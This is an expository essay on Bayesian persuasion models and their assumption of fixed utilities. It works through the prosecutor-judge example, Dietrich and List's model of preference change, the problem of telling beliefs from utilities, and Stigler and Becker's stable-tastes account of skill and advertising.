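# Messages that change preferences rather than beliefs: a limit of Bayesian persuasion models

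## Bayesian persuasion and its assumption of fixed utilities

Bayesian persuasion is an economic model of how one party can influence another's actions by choosing what the other learns. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gave the model its standard form. The model is the central case of information design, the study of which rules for releasing information best serve a given purpose. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) lists applications to school grades, bank stress tests, medical research and the placement of police patrols.

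In the Bayesian persuasion model, a message can change a reader's beliefs but not her preferences. Real persuaders do not seem to be limited in this way. A surgeon can quote a survival rate or the equivalent death rate, and a preacher may hope to change what listeners care about. Whether such messages fall outside the model, and what happens to its results if they do, depends on the model's exact assumptions.

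### The parts of the model

The model has two players, a sender and a receiver. The receiver chooses an action, and how well it turns out depends on a fact she does not know, called the state. Each player has a utility function that assigns a number to every pair of an action a and a state ω. The receiver's is u(a, ω) and the sender's is v(a, ω). A player who is unsure of the state ranks actions by expected utility, which is the average utility across states, weighted by each state's probability. Both players start with the same probabilities over states, called the prior.

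The sender's only instrument is a signal. A signal is a rule, fixed in advance, that gives the probability of each message in each state. Events then run in a set order. The sender picks a signal, and the receiver sees which one he picked. Chance settles the state, and then settles the message with the probabilities that the signal lays down for that state. The receiver reads the message, revises her prior into a posterior by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected utility under that posterior. For a message s, the rule is:

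posterior of ω = (probability of s in state ω × prior of ω) ÷ (overall probability of s)

The model also assumes commitment, meaning that once the sender has picked the signal, he cannot distort or suppress the message it produces. This is a strong assumption, and Kamenica and Gentzkow defend it with cases such as drug trials, whose designs researchers must register before they enrol any patient. They also show that the outcomes stay the same if the sender may conceal results, as long as the receiver can verify whatever the sender discloses. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies a sender who runs experiments and then decides which outcomes to reveal. In the simpler case where the sender's preferences do not depend on the state, there is always an experiment that gives the receiver the same distribution of posteriors as full commitment would. A sender with commitment does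 at least as well as he would in any other communication game, so the model gives an upper bound on what he can gain from information alone.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow introduce the model with a prosecutor (the sender) and a judge (the receiver). The defendant is either guilty or innocent, and both players put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The judge gets utility 1 from a just verdict and 0 from an unjust one. If she believes the defendant is guilty with probability μ, convicting has expected utility μ and acquitting has 1 − μ, so she convicts when μ is 0.5 or more. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and in the model an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers.) The prosecutor gets 1 from a conviction and 0 from an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

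The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. By law he must report the full outcome of the investigation. If it uncovers nothing, the judge's probability of guilt stays at 0.3 and she always acquits. If it uncovers everything, she convicts all the guilty defendants and no others, or 30 percent of the total.

He can do better with an investigation that is only partly informative. It produces one of two messages, g (for guilt) or i (for innocence). If the defendant is guilty, it always produces g. If the defendant is innocent, it produces g with probability 3/7 and i with probability 4/7. For 100 defendants, the results are as follows:

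| | Message g | Message i | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Judge's posterior of guilt | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Verdict | Convict | Acquit | |

The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent. She is not deceived, because she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions, and her posterior after each message is correct.

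Under the optimal signal, the judge is certain of innocence when she acquits, because sending i for a guilty defendant would lose the prosecutor a conviction. When she convicts, she is only just willing to, because if she were any surer of guilt, the prosecutor could have secured more convictions by sending g for more innocent defendants. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove general versions of both properties.

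### Bayes plausibility and the concave closure

The two posteriors in the example average to the prior: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. This property, called Bayes plausibility, holds for every signal. If the judge expected the investigation to raise her belief in guilt on average, she should already hold that higher belief.

Bayes plausibility is also the only restriction. For any set of posteriors that average to the prior, some signal produces them. In that signal, the probability of message s in state ω is the posterior of ω after s, times the overall probability of s, divided by the prior of ω. For message g and an innocent defendant, that is 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or 3/7, as above.

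The sender can therefore choose a distribution of posteriors directly instead of a forensic test. In the prosecutor's case, every conviction needs a posterior of at least 0.5, and the average posterior must be 0.3, so the probability of conviction cannot exceed 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6.

In more complicated problems, a graph can be used to find the sender's best signal. The value function gives the sender's expected utility when the receiver acts on posterior μ. For the prosecutor, it is 0 when μ is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. A signal that splits the prior into two posteriors gives the sender a weighted average of the value function at those posteriors. On the graph, this average is the height, directly above the prior, of the straight line joining the two points. The sender's maximum expected utility is the greatest height above the prior that such a line can reach. Plotting this maximum for every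 prior gives the concave closure, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below the value function. It looks like a string pulled tight over the top of the graph.

In the prosecutor example, the concave closure equals 2μ up to μ = 0.5 and 1 afterwards. At the prior of 0.3 it is therefore 0.6, while the value function is 0. The sender gains from persuasion exactly when the closure is above the value function at the prior. Revealing nothing is optimal if the value function is concave, and revealing everything is optimal if it is convex.

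Kamenica traces the model's method to earlier work that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler did in the 1960s for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They studied whether American negotiating tactics might reveal facts about the country's arsenal.

### What the results depend on

These results depend on three assumptions. The first is that the receiver's utility is fixed. Kamenica and Gentzkow rule out payments to the receiver and anything else that would affect her payoffs. The judge's threshold is 0.5 because she considers the two kinds of wrong verdict equally bad, and it stays at 0.5 however the prosecutor presents his findings. If his presentation could lower the threshold, the ceiling of 0.6 would no longer hold.

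The second assumption is belief sufficiency, which means that a message affects the receiver's action only through the posterior it produces. Kamenica and Gentzkow's earlier working paper, *Bayesian Persuasion* (2009), makes this the distinguishing feature of the class of games it studies. Two messages that lead to the same posterior must lead to the same action, whatever their wording, tone or order. Without this assumption, the value function could not be a function of the posterior, so it could not be graphed against it. The assumption also means that the sender loses nothing by replacing evidence with bare recommendations, such as "convict" or "acquit".

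Kamenica and Gentzkow point out one setting where the step fails, in which several receivers get private messages and care about each other's actions. In an auction, for example, a bidder with the same belief about the object for sale may bid differently if she thinks her rivals are well informed. But the difference still comes from her beliefs, in this case about the other bidders, so this exception does not cover a message that works by its wording.

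A message can violate belief sufficiency without violating fixed utility, though the two assumptions are easy to confuse. For example, a message that led the judge to overlook one of her options would change her action without changing her posterior or her utility.

The third assumption is Bayes plausibility, which requires a receiver who knows how the signal is generated and updates on it correctly. A judge who forgot that the prosecutor had chosen the tests to suit himself could, on average, assign guilt a probability above the prior of 0.3. She would be mistaken about the facts, without any change in her preferences.

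### Why the receiver cannot expect to lose

The prosecutor raises his chance of a conviction from 0 to 0.6, and the judge is no worse off. Without an investigation, she acquits everyone and is right in 70 cases out of 100. With the prosecutor's preferred investigation, she is right in all 40 acquittals and half of the 60 convictions, which is again 70 cases. Her 30 errors change from acquitting guilty people to convicting innocent ones, but her utility function counts both kinds of error as equally bad.

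This is an instance of a general theorem about free information. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the best-known proof, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, and follows the idea back through Leonard Savage and Janina Hosiasson to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. The argument is short:

1. Let a₀ be the action that is best for the receiver under her prior.
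2. After any message, she takes the action that is best under her new posterior. By that posterior, it is at least as good as a₀.
3. Average over all the messages. Her expected utility with the signal is at least the average, over messages, of the expected utility of a₀.
4. The posteriors average to the prior, so the average in step 3 is just the expected utility of a₀ under the prior. That is what she would have had without the signal.

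The receiver gains from the messages unless one action is at least tied for best after every message. The judge gains nothing from the investigation because acquittal is best after i and tied for best after g.

The guarantee holds in advance and on average, so a particular message can still mislead, and half of the judge's convictions are wrong. It is also judged by the receiver's own beliefs and utilities, so it does not protect the innocent defendants. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the guarantee to receivers who learn from uncertain evidence. But Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that it can fail for agents whose beliefs or desires are imprecise, meaning that no single set of numbers represents them. For example, a person who has not settled what she wants may have no single utility function to put into step 1.

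The proof also uses the same utility function throughout. Kamenica and Gentzkow infer from their results that if persuasion systematically harms receivers in the real world, limited rationality may be the reason. That inference is sound as long as utilities stay fixed. If a message can change them, a receiver might do worse by her original utility function without reasoning incorrectly.

### A receiver who does not know what she will like

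The model allows for uncertain tastes, because the state can be any unknown fact that affects payoffs, including how much the receiver would enjoy something. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a firm and a single consumer. The state is the quality of the match between the product and her taste, a number between 0 and 1, which is also the utility she would get from buying. She buys when the match she expects is at least as high as the known utility of her next-best option. The firm chooses how she may try the product, for instance how long a test drive to offer.

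Initially, she would not buy. The firm's best trial leaves some consumers like her sure that the product is not for them and the rest just hopeful enough to buy. As in the judge example, the firm takes the whole gain, and the consumer is no better off in expectation than without a trial.

In the model, the test drive changes the buyer's estimate of how well the car suits her, though an onlooker might say it changed what she wanted. Her utility function assigns the same value to each action in each state before and after the drive. Bayes plausibility still applies, so no trial can raise her estimate on average. Kamenica notes that uncertainty about the state is uncertainty about one's preferences over actions.

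The model can also handle a sender who does not know the receiver's utility. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention a judge with a private aversion to convicting the innocent. Suppose her threshold is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2/3, where 2/3 is the threshold of a judge who counts a wrongful conviction as twice as bad as a wrongful acquittal. The prosecutor's value function now has two steps, at heights 0.5 and 1, and he uses the concave closure as before. He does best by satisfying the stricter threshold, which yields a conviction with probability 0.3 ÷ 2/3 = 0.45. Aiming at the laxer threshold would yield only 0.3. The prosecutor is unsure of the judge's utility but cannot change it.

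### What the authors mean by persuasion

Kamenica and Gentzkow distinguish two ways to get a person to do something. One is to provide incentives, which they define as anything that changes marginal utility, such as a payment, a threat or goods that make the action more rewarding. The other is persuasion, "by which we mean anything which changes beliefs."

Other authors draw these distinctions differently. Kamenica adds technology as a third way to change behaviour, covering interventions that make an outcome easier to achieve, and he includes some nudges in this category. One example is teaching drivers to open the car door with the far hand, which makes them turn and see a passing cyclist. Little (2023), in an overview of formal models, counts as persuasion any attempt to change a receiver's beliefs or behaviour in the sender's favour, though the models he analyses all have fully rational,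 Bayesian receivers.

A sermon that makes a listener care more about the poor fits awkwardly into any of these schemes. It counts as an incentive under the first definition because it changes the marginal utility of giving. But unlike a payment or a threat, it changes how much the listener cares about what happens to someone else, rather than what will happen to him if he gives or refuses.

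## How a preference change differs from a belief change

A sermon on poverty could lead a listener to give money because he learns that the parish fund is well run, or because he comes to care more about the people it helps. Someone who sees only the donation cannot tell which happened, and both may have happened.

### Four things a message can change

In the standard model, a person chooses the option with the highest expected utility. A message could affect her choice in four ways:

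| What changes | The listener at the sermon | The judge in the prosecutor's case |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about states | He learns that the fund wastes little money | Her probability of guilt rises from 0.3 to 0.5 |
| The set of possibilities she has in mind | It occurs to him for the first time that he could leave money in his will | It occurs to her for the first time that a witness may have taken a bribe |
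| Decision weights | He always thought hunger was bad, and now takes it into account when he decides what to spend | She puts guilt at 0.3 but decides as if it were 0.5 |
| Utilities over fully described outcomes | He comes to care more about other people's hunger, compared with his own comfort | She comes to think that acquitting the guilty is worse than convicting the innocent |

Bayes' rule describes only changes in beliefs about states. It revises probabilities a person already has, so it cannot describe the discovery of a possibility that had never occurred to her and that she had given no probability. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, models people who become aware of new outcomes or new states, or who start to make finer distinctions among them. He needs separate rules for how their probabilities and utilities then change.

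A decision weight is how much an outcome or attribute counts in a choice, as distinct from how likely or how good it is. In the standard model, an outcome's weight is its probability. The judge in the table departs from that model even though her beliefs and values have not changed.

### Preferences over options and over outcomes

The word "preference" can refer to a ranking of options or a ranking of outcomes. Suppose the listener is choosing between giving to the parish fund and giving to a national charity. A gift to the fund has utility 10 for him if the fund is well run and 0 if it is not, while a gift to the charity has utility 6 either way. If he gives the fund a 0.5 chance of being well run, a gift to it has an expected utility of 5 and he prefers the charity. If the sermon raises that probability to 0.8, the expected utility rises to 8 and he prefers the fund. His preference between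 the options has reversed, but he ranks the three possible outcomes as he did before.

A person's preferences over options can change whenever her beliefs do, so a change in those preferences does not show that a message has changed her values. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, distinguish these belief-driven changes, in which a person learns something about what she already wants, from fundamental changes in what she wants.

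We can distinguish a preference change from a belief change only if the description of an outcome includes everything the person cares about. Imagine a shopper who stops buying a brand of shoes when she learns that children make them. If the outcome is "owning these shoes", its utility to her seems to have fallen. If it is "owning shoes that children made", she may have disliked it all along and only now learned that she was buying such shoes. Theorists disagree about how many apparent changes in taste they can redescribe as changes in belief, and some, such as Richard Bradley, have built models in which people revise their desires as well as their beliefs.

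A fact can also cause a preference change without giving a reason for it. After learning that a friend has died, someone may lose her taste for parties, though she has learned nothing about what parties are like. The test for a preference change is whether her old utilities, combined with her new beliefs, would produce her new choices. If they would, there is no need to suppose that her preferences over outcomes have changed.

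### Dietrich and List's model

*A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) formally models preference changes that do not come from learning. It describes each option by its position on several dimensions. For a car, these might include convenience, energy efficiency and price. At any time, only some of the dimensions motivate the person. She has one preference ranking for each possible set of motivating dimensions, so her preferences can change when a dimension enters or leaves the set. Her beliefs about where the options lie need not change. A voter, for example, may always have known where the parties stand on religion and only later start to care about it.

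Two axioms connect these rankings:

1. If two options have the same position on every dimension in S, she is indifferent between them.
2. If a further dimension starts to motivate her, her preference between two options can change only if they differ on that dimension.

The second axiom is a simplified version of the one in Dietrich and List's theorem. Their version applies only when every possible addition to S would change her preference between the two options, and it then requires the options to differ on at least one dimension outside S.

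The theorem assumes that preferences are continuous and that at least three of the dimensions could each produce a strict preference on their own. Under those conditions, the axioms hold exactly when each dimension j has a value function vⱼ such that the person ranks options by:

u_S(x) = the sum of vⱼ(xⱼ) over all dimensions j in S

The main steps of the proof are as follows:

1. Take two options and alter them so that they match on every dimension outside S. By the first axiom, she is indifferent between each option and its altered version, so her preference between the two stays the same.
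2. The altered options differ only on dimensions in S. By the second axiom, her preference between them would be the same if every dimension motivated her.
3. Her preferences when everything motivates her therefore settle her preferences for every smaller set. They also have a property called separability: when two options match on some dimensions, it makes no difference at what level they match.
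4. A classic theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu shows that preferences of this kind can take the form of a sum of values, one for each dimension. When she compares the altered options, the terms for dimensions outside S are equal and cancel out.

The value functions do not depend on S. Ten dimensions give 1,024 possible sets S, and without the axioms each set could have its own utility function. Under the axioms, ten value functions are enough for all the sets.

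Dietrich and List illustrate the model with buyers who moved from large cars to small ones as climate change became a political issue. In the table below, the value of each car on each dimension is simply its score, and the scores are invented:

| What motivates the buyer | Large car (convenience 8, efficiency 2) | Small car (convenience 5, efficiency 9) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | 8 | 5 | Large car |
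| Efficiency | 2 | 9 | Small car |
| Both | 10 | 14 | Small car |

The model also allows for ordinary learning. When a choice has uncertain results, each option is a lottery over outcomes. New information changes the probabilities in the lottery, while a change in S changes the utilities of the outcomes.

In terms of the fourfold distinction, a change in S is a change in both decision weights and utilities. The weight of a dimension switches between 0 and 1, which changes the utility u_S of a fully described outcome. The value of each position on each dimension stays fixed. The model can therefore describe someone who stops caring whether his neighbours suffer, but not someone who used to enjoy their suffering and now hates it, because that change would require a new value function.

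A theorist who explains choices by changes in what motivates a person must limit those changes, or the theory could explain any choice. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, address this problem using a version of the model in which each option either has or lacks certain properties. To make predictions, a theorist must specify which sets of properties can motivate a person, which observable situations make each set relevant, or how the person ranks combinations of properties. Even one such assumption can make the model testable. For example, if no more than three properties can motivate a person at once, that person can sort options into at most eight levels, since there are only eight combinations of three properties. Similarly, a theorist who claims that an advertisement changed someone's preferences should specify which dimension it made relevant and which other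 choices should change as a result, because the claim yields no predictions otherwise.

### Do their cases involve a change of preference?

Dietrich and List's best-known case is a businessman who survives a plane crash and then devotes his life to charity. They find it unsatisfactory to say that he merely learned something from the crash, but he may have. If the crash persuaded him that he could die soon, he would have less use for money, even with the same utilities as before. In that case, a table of death rates should have had much the same effect on him, and he should go back to business if he finds out that his life expectancy is normal. If he already knew the risks of flying and keeps up his charity work even after finding that out, a change of preference is the better explanation.

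Another of their examples is a racist who gives up his racism after bonding with a new neighbour. This is a weaker example of a preference change, because racist preferences often rest on false beliefs about what people are like, and getting to know a neighbour is a good way to correct those beliefs.

The most convincing example of a preference change is a poor person who becomes rich and stops caring about poverty, while remembering everything he knew about it. Dietrich and List point out that dimensions can lose their power to motivate as well as gain it, whereas learning only adds information. However, if he wanted good public hospitals only because he might need one, rather than for other people's sake, his new wealth explains the change without any new preferences.

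In all of these cases an experience, not a message, changes the person. Dietrich and List come closer to persuasion when they discuss what the political scientist William Riker called heresthetics, in which a politician gains support by getting voters to see a choice in terms of a different dimension. They connect this with research on American voting, which found that race had displaced class as the main dividing line between the parties by 2000. They acknowledge that real cases are more complicated, since parties may change their positions while voters change what they care about.

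### Two tests for a message

One way to look for a preference change is to study a receiver who already knows the state. Bayes' rule does not change a probability of 0 or 1, so a message that only informs her about the state should not affect her choice. If a judge has seen proof that the defendant was abroad at the time of the crime, and still convicts him after a moving speech by the prosecutor, her reason cannot be that she learned he was guilty.

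It is hard to be sure that a receiver knows everything relevant. A regular donor may know all the facts in a charity's letter and still infer from its arrival that the charity is short of money. She may also draw conclusions from the wording if she thinks the writer chose it for a reason. Even if she learned nothing from the message, it may have reminded her of an option or changed her decision weights, so a response does not prove that her utilities have changed. A lack of response does not rule out a change either, because the change may have been too small to affect her choice.

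The other test uses Bayes plausibility. If utilities are fixed, an action's expected utility, averaged over all messages, equals its expected utility under the prior. So correct learning can raise an action's expected utility after some messages only if it lowers it after others.

In the prosecutor's example, the value of convicting is the judge's probability of guilt, so it averages to the prior of 0.3. The value of acquitting starts at 0.7. It falls to 0.5 after message g or rises to 1 after message i, and its average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7.

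Choices do not average out in this way. The judge's conviction rate rises from 0 to 60 percent, although the average value of convicting has not changed. Her verdict depends only on which action has the higher value, so a small change near her threshold reverses it, while a large change elsewhere may have no effect. A finding that a message increased donations or sales is therefore not, on its own, evidence of a preference change. To detect one, researchers have to measure how much people value an option, on a scale proportional to expected utility. The price a person would pay is suitable only if she is risk-neutral and money is worth the same to her in every state.

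The averaging test also fails if the truth is the same for everyone in a study, because the average has to include the messages people would have received if the facts had been different. When the defendant is guilty, the judge always receives g, so her posterior is 0.5, above her prior of 0.3. When the defendant is innocent, her posterior averages 3/7 × 0.5, or about 0.21. She updates correctly in every trial, but the average is 0.3 only if 30% of the defendants in the sample are guilty. If researchers tell all the participants in a study that a vaccine works, and it does, the study resembles a court where every defendant is guilty. Correct learning predicts that the participants' valuations should rise on average.

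A better design would use many cases in which the facts vary, such as a hundred products of which participants know that thirty are good. If their average valuation still rose after the messages, either their utilities changed or they updated incorrectly. If they were wrong about how many products were good, the average could also move without any change in preferences. An unchanged average would not prove that utilities stayed fixed, since increases after some messages might cancel out decreases after others.

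### Why choices alone cannot separate beliefs from utilities

Both tests rely on knowing something about the receiver's beliefs. Her choices before and after a message may not show whether her beliefs or her utilities changed, because an expected-utility calculation multiplies the probability of each state by a utility. Drèze (2018) states in *Subjective Expected Utility with State-Dependent but Action/Observation-Independent Preferences* that if utilities can depend on the state, only these products affect decisions, and standard choice data cannot separate the two factors.

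For example, suppose bet A pays out only in state 1 and bet B pays out only in state 2, and any other result has utility 0. Two people might value the bets as follows:

| | Probabilities of states 1 and 2 | Utility if A pays out | Utility if B pays out | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5, 0.5 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 25 |
| Beth | 0.25, 0.75 | 120 | 33⅓ | 30 | 25 |

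Beth's utilities are Ann's multiplied by 2 in state 1 and by 2/3 in state 2. Since 0.25 × 2 and 0.75 × 2/3 both equal 0.5, the two women would make the same choice from any set of bets. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) gives the general rule. One set of probabilities can replace another without changing any choices if the utilities in each state are multiplied by that state's old probability divided by its new one. This works whenever no state has probability 0 in either set. *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler) also derives a form of expected utility in which utilities depend on events and the probabilities are not unique.

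The same problem would arise in court, where either of two changes could lead a judge who used to acquit to convict after hearing a speech. The probability she assigns to the defendant's guilt may have risen from 0.3 to at least 0.5. Or it may still be 0.3, and she may now consider a wrongful acquittal at least 7/3 times as bad as a wrongful conviction, since 0.3 × 7/3 = 0.7, the probability of innocence.

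The usual solution is to assume that a given outcome has the same utility in every state, which leaves only one possible set of probabilities. Tsakas shows how this can go wrong, using the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If she values money equally in both states, her indifference implies that she puts his chance of recovery at 0.9. But she might value money more if he were well enough to enjoy it with her. If she would value it three times as much, the same indifference implies a probability of 0.75. The economist Robert Aumann raised a similar example in letters to Leonard Savage, who had developed the standard theory. Tsakas quotes Savage's reply that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along."

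Both descriptions predict that she will buy the same insurance. Many economists treat preferences as only a summary of choices, and on that view there may be no further fact about which description is correct. Strohmaier and Messerli treat preferences as real mental states, and Tsakas takes a similar view of beliefs. The difference has practical consequences for persuasion, because Bayes plausibility limits how far a sender can move beliefs but places no limit on utilities.

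### What further evidence could separate them

One remedy is to ask people for their beliefs, and researchers often pay for accurate answers to encourage honesty. But a paid answer works like a bet, so the best answer depends partly on how much the person values money in each state. In Tsakas's example, the wife may think her husband has a 0.5 chance of recovery. If money is worth three times as much to her when he recovers as when he doesn't, her best answer under a common payment rule is 0.75. A message that changed only how much she values money in each state would therefore seem to have changed her beliefs. Unpaid answers avoid this distortion but give her no financial reason to answer carefully.

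Tsakas's own method is to ask the wife about a related fact in which she has no separate stake. Suppose her husband has entered a drug trial, with a known 0.5 chance of receiving the drug. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she does not care which treatment he had, so she has no reason to distort her answers about it. She says that the chance he received the drug is 0.8 if he recovers and 0.4 if he does not. If x is her overall probability that he recovers, then 0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) must equal 0.5, so x = 0.25. Her probability that he recovers if he does not receive the drug is therefore 0.1. The method assumes, among other things, that she has no other reason to care about the drug, such as its side effects, and that she accepts the stated odds of receiving it.

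Drèze uses actions and news that change the probabilities. His example is a sailor who is planning to cross the Atlantic when a storm may be coming. Taking on extra crew would make it less likely that the storm breaks his mast, and tomorrow's forecast will change the probability that he meets the storm at all. With only two states, the reasoning is simple. Find a change in payoffs that he values equally whether the probability of state 1 is p or q. If the change is worth d₁ to him in state 1 and d₂ in state 2, then:

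p × d₁ + (1 − p) × d₂ = q × d₁ + (1 − q) × d₂

When p and q differ, this can be true only if d₁ = d₂. The researcher has now found gains with the same utility in both states, which gives the two utility scales a common unit. The researcher can then infer the sailor's probabilities from his other choices.

Other approaches require different kinds of data. Drèze and Rustichini's survey for the *Handbook of Utility Theory* mentions hypothetical preferences, such as what a person would choose if the probabilities were different. Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* shows that choices can often reveal both beliefs and utilities if people depart from expected utility in certain ways. In a laboratory, researchers can set the probabilities, for instance by drawing a ball from an urn in front of the participants. If participants accept those odds both before and after a message, a change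 in their beliefs about the odds cannot explain a change in their bets.

Drèze assumes that news changes the sailor's probabilities but not his utilities. A researcher who suspects that a message changes utilities therefore cannot use that message as the news. She would have to measure beliefs and utilities both before and after the message, each time using neutral information such as a weather forecast.

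## The argument that tastes are stable and only beliefs change

If choices cannot show whether a message changed beliefs or utilities, one response is to assume that utilities never change. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) is the best-known defence of this assumption. The title is Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes", which people usually take as advice to drop a quarrel once it comes down to taste. Stigler and Becker take it to mean that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, are the same for everyone and will still be there next year.

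If tastes are stable, a sermon or an advertisement that seems to change what people want must be changing something else. For a Bayesian persuasion model to apply, that must be a belief.

### Stigler and Becker's premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Everyone has much the same tastes, and these last. They are tastes for basic goods, which Stigler and Becker call commodities, such as music appreciation or social distinction.
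2. Nobody can buy a commodity. Households produce commodities from the things they buy, their own time and their skills.
3. Each commodity has a shadow price, which is what it costs the household to produce one more unit. Differences in behaviour come from differences in shadow prices and incomes. Skill and information matter because they affect shadow prices.
4. This approach explains more than appeals to taste do. An economist who attributes a change in behaviour to a change in taste stops there, while one who rules that out has to keep looking for a cause.

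The first three premises describe a type of model, and the fourth is the reason for using it. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof", since it is a claim about the world rather than about logic. They support it by explaining addiction, habit, advertising and fashion, which seem to involve changes in taste, without assuming that tastes change. For example, older people may keep to old customs because they have fewer years left to benefit from learning new ones. Shoppers may drop last year's clothes because they want social distinction, and clothes provide it only while they are new.

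### Skill that looks like a change of taste

Stigler and Becker's main example comes from the economist Alfred Marshall, who observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. They reply that his taste stays the same while his skill at listening grows. The appreciation he produces depends on his skill and the hours he spends listening, and his skill depends on his education and how much music he has appreciated before.

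In the simplest version, appreciation equals skill multiplied by hours. If an hour of a listener's time is worth $20, a unit of appreciation costs her $20 when her skill is 1 and $10 when her skill is 2. (Stigler and Becker's formula also subtracts the value of the time today's listening will save her later by building her skill.) As the cost falls, she consumes more appreciation. Whether she also spends more hours listening depends on her elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which her consumption rises when the cost falls by one percent.

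For heroin, the process runs in reverse. The commodity is euphoria, and past use reduces the user's capacity to produce it, so each unit costs more. The table below uses invented numbers for both cases:

| | Skill or capacity | Cost per unit | Units enjoyed | Hours or doses used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either case at the start | 1 | $20 | 10 | 10 |
| Music later, elasticity 1.5 | 2 | $10 | 28.3 | 14.1 |
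| Music later, elasticity 0.5 | 2 | $10 | 14.1 | 7.1 |
| Heroin later, elasticity 1.5 | 0.5 | $40 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Heroin later, elasticity 0.5 | 0.5 | $40 | 7.1 | 14.1 |

In the second and last rows, use rises from 10 to 14.1, but neither person's tastes have changed. The music lover enjoys far more than before, and the heroin user enjoys less. Someone who saw only the hours and doses might wrongly conclude that both had acquired a stronger taste.

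### Learning is different from gaining skill

Some apparent changes of taste are cases of learning, and it is easy to read Stigler and Becker as claiming that all of them are. The paper *Preference Discovery* gives the example of one of its authors, who expected to dislike celeriac but liked it when she tried it. Trying it changed her estimate of how much she would enjoy it, much as a test drive changes a buyer's estimate of a car.

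In Stigler and Becker's model, the music listener knows from the start how much her skill will grow, and she listens more when she is young because of it. She has no uncertainty to resolve, so the model explains her behaviour without any change in belief.

Several signs can distinguish learning about one's tastes from building skill. A reliable report from someone with the same palate could replace a first taste of celeriac, but no report can replace years of listening. Some people who try celeriac will learn that it is as bad as they feared, whereas in the model, listening builds everyone's skill. Learning about one's tastes also comes to an end. In the gradual-learning model of *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018), a person who has learned her future taste has no remaining uncertainty about it.

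For persuasion theory, the difference matters because the receiver chooses an action, such as going to a concert, and not a quantity of appreciation. Let U be her utility from appreciation M and other commodities Z. Since M depends on hours t and skill S, we can write:

U(M(t, S), Z) = V(t, Z; S)

U never changes, but V, which ranks hours at concerts against other things, changes whenever her skill does. In Bayesian persuasion, the receiver's utility function corresponds to V. A teacher who trains her to follow a fugue makes the next concert more valuable to her, even if her beliefs about what the orchestra will play and how well stay the same. This training is a case of what Kamenica calls technology, which makes an outcome easier to achieve. So if Stigler and Becker are right about music, tastes are stable, but a message can still change what people do without changing their beliefs about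 the state.

*Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) offers another reading, in which experience forms the consumer's values themselves. Assuming fixed tastes then means assuming that her values have already settled, which is reasonable if her surroundings stay the same for long enough. If her surroundings change faster than her values can settle, she has no fixed utility function for the model to use.

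### Advertising as information and as a complement

John Kenneth Galbraith argued that the central function of advertising is to create desires. Stigler and Becker answer that advertising changes what people believe a product will do for them. In their model, the amount of a commodity a household gets from a product is the quantity it buys multiplied by g, a factor that rises with advertising. The commodity's shadow price is the product's price divided by g.

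Suppose that shoppers can get prestige from cars, furs and parties at $25 a unit. A necklace that they expect to bring four units can sell for $100. If advertising raises their estimate to five units, the necklace can sell for $125, even though their taste for prestige has not changed. Stigler and Becker predict from this that a firm may have more reason to advertise when its product competes closely with other sources of the same commodity, such as prestige.

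This account works through beliefs, but the beliefs need not be accurate. Stigler and Becker allow the knowledge that advertising produces to be "real or fancied", and in their model more advertising always raises g. Some facts could have that effect on a careful reasoner. If berries contain vitamin C, telling everyone so may raise everyone's estimate of them. But if advertising would raise estimates of the necklace by the same amount whether or not the necklace brought prestige, a buyer who knew this would ignore the advertising. Relying on fancied knowledge therefore keeps tastes fixed but violates Bayes plausibility.

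Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, take a different approach, which also covers advertisements that contain no information. They treat an advertisement as a good that complements the product, meaning that having one makes the other more valuable. *Accounting for Tastes*, a Chicago Booth article on the theory, reports Murphy's comparison with films and popcorn. It also gives Becker and Murphy's explanation of a psychological study in which people paid more attention to advertisements for a car after they had bought it. If the two are complements, owning the car should make its advertisements more enjoyable. A buyer who wanted only information would have had more use for them before the purchase.

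An advertisement can be a complement without being pleasant. Quiggin (2006), in *becker and murphy on advertising*, contrasts advertisements that make shoes more enjoyable to wear, by helping the wearer feel like a basketball star, with those that make people discontented with what they already own. Both kinds can increase sales. The second might work as follows, on invented numbers:

| | Utility with old shoes | Utility with new shoes, before paying | Gain from the new shoes |
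|---|---|---|---|
| Without the advertisement | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| With the advertisement | −4 | 4 | 8 |

If the price is worth 7 to the shopper, she buys the shoes only after seeing the advertisement. She ends up with 4 − 7 = −3, but would have had 0 if she had never seen it. She has made no mistake, and a single utility function covers all four cases.

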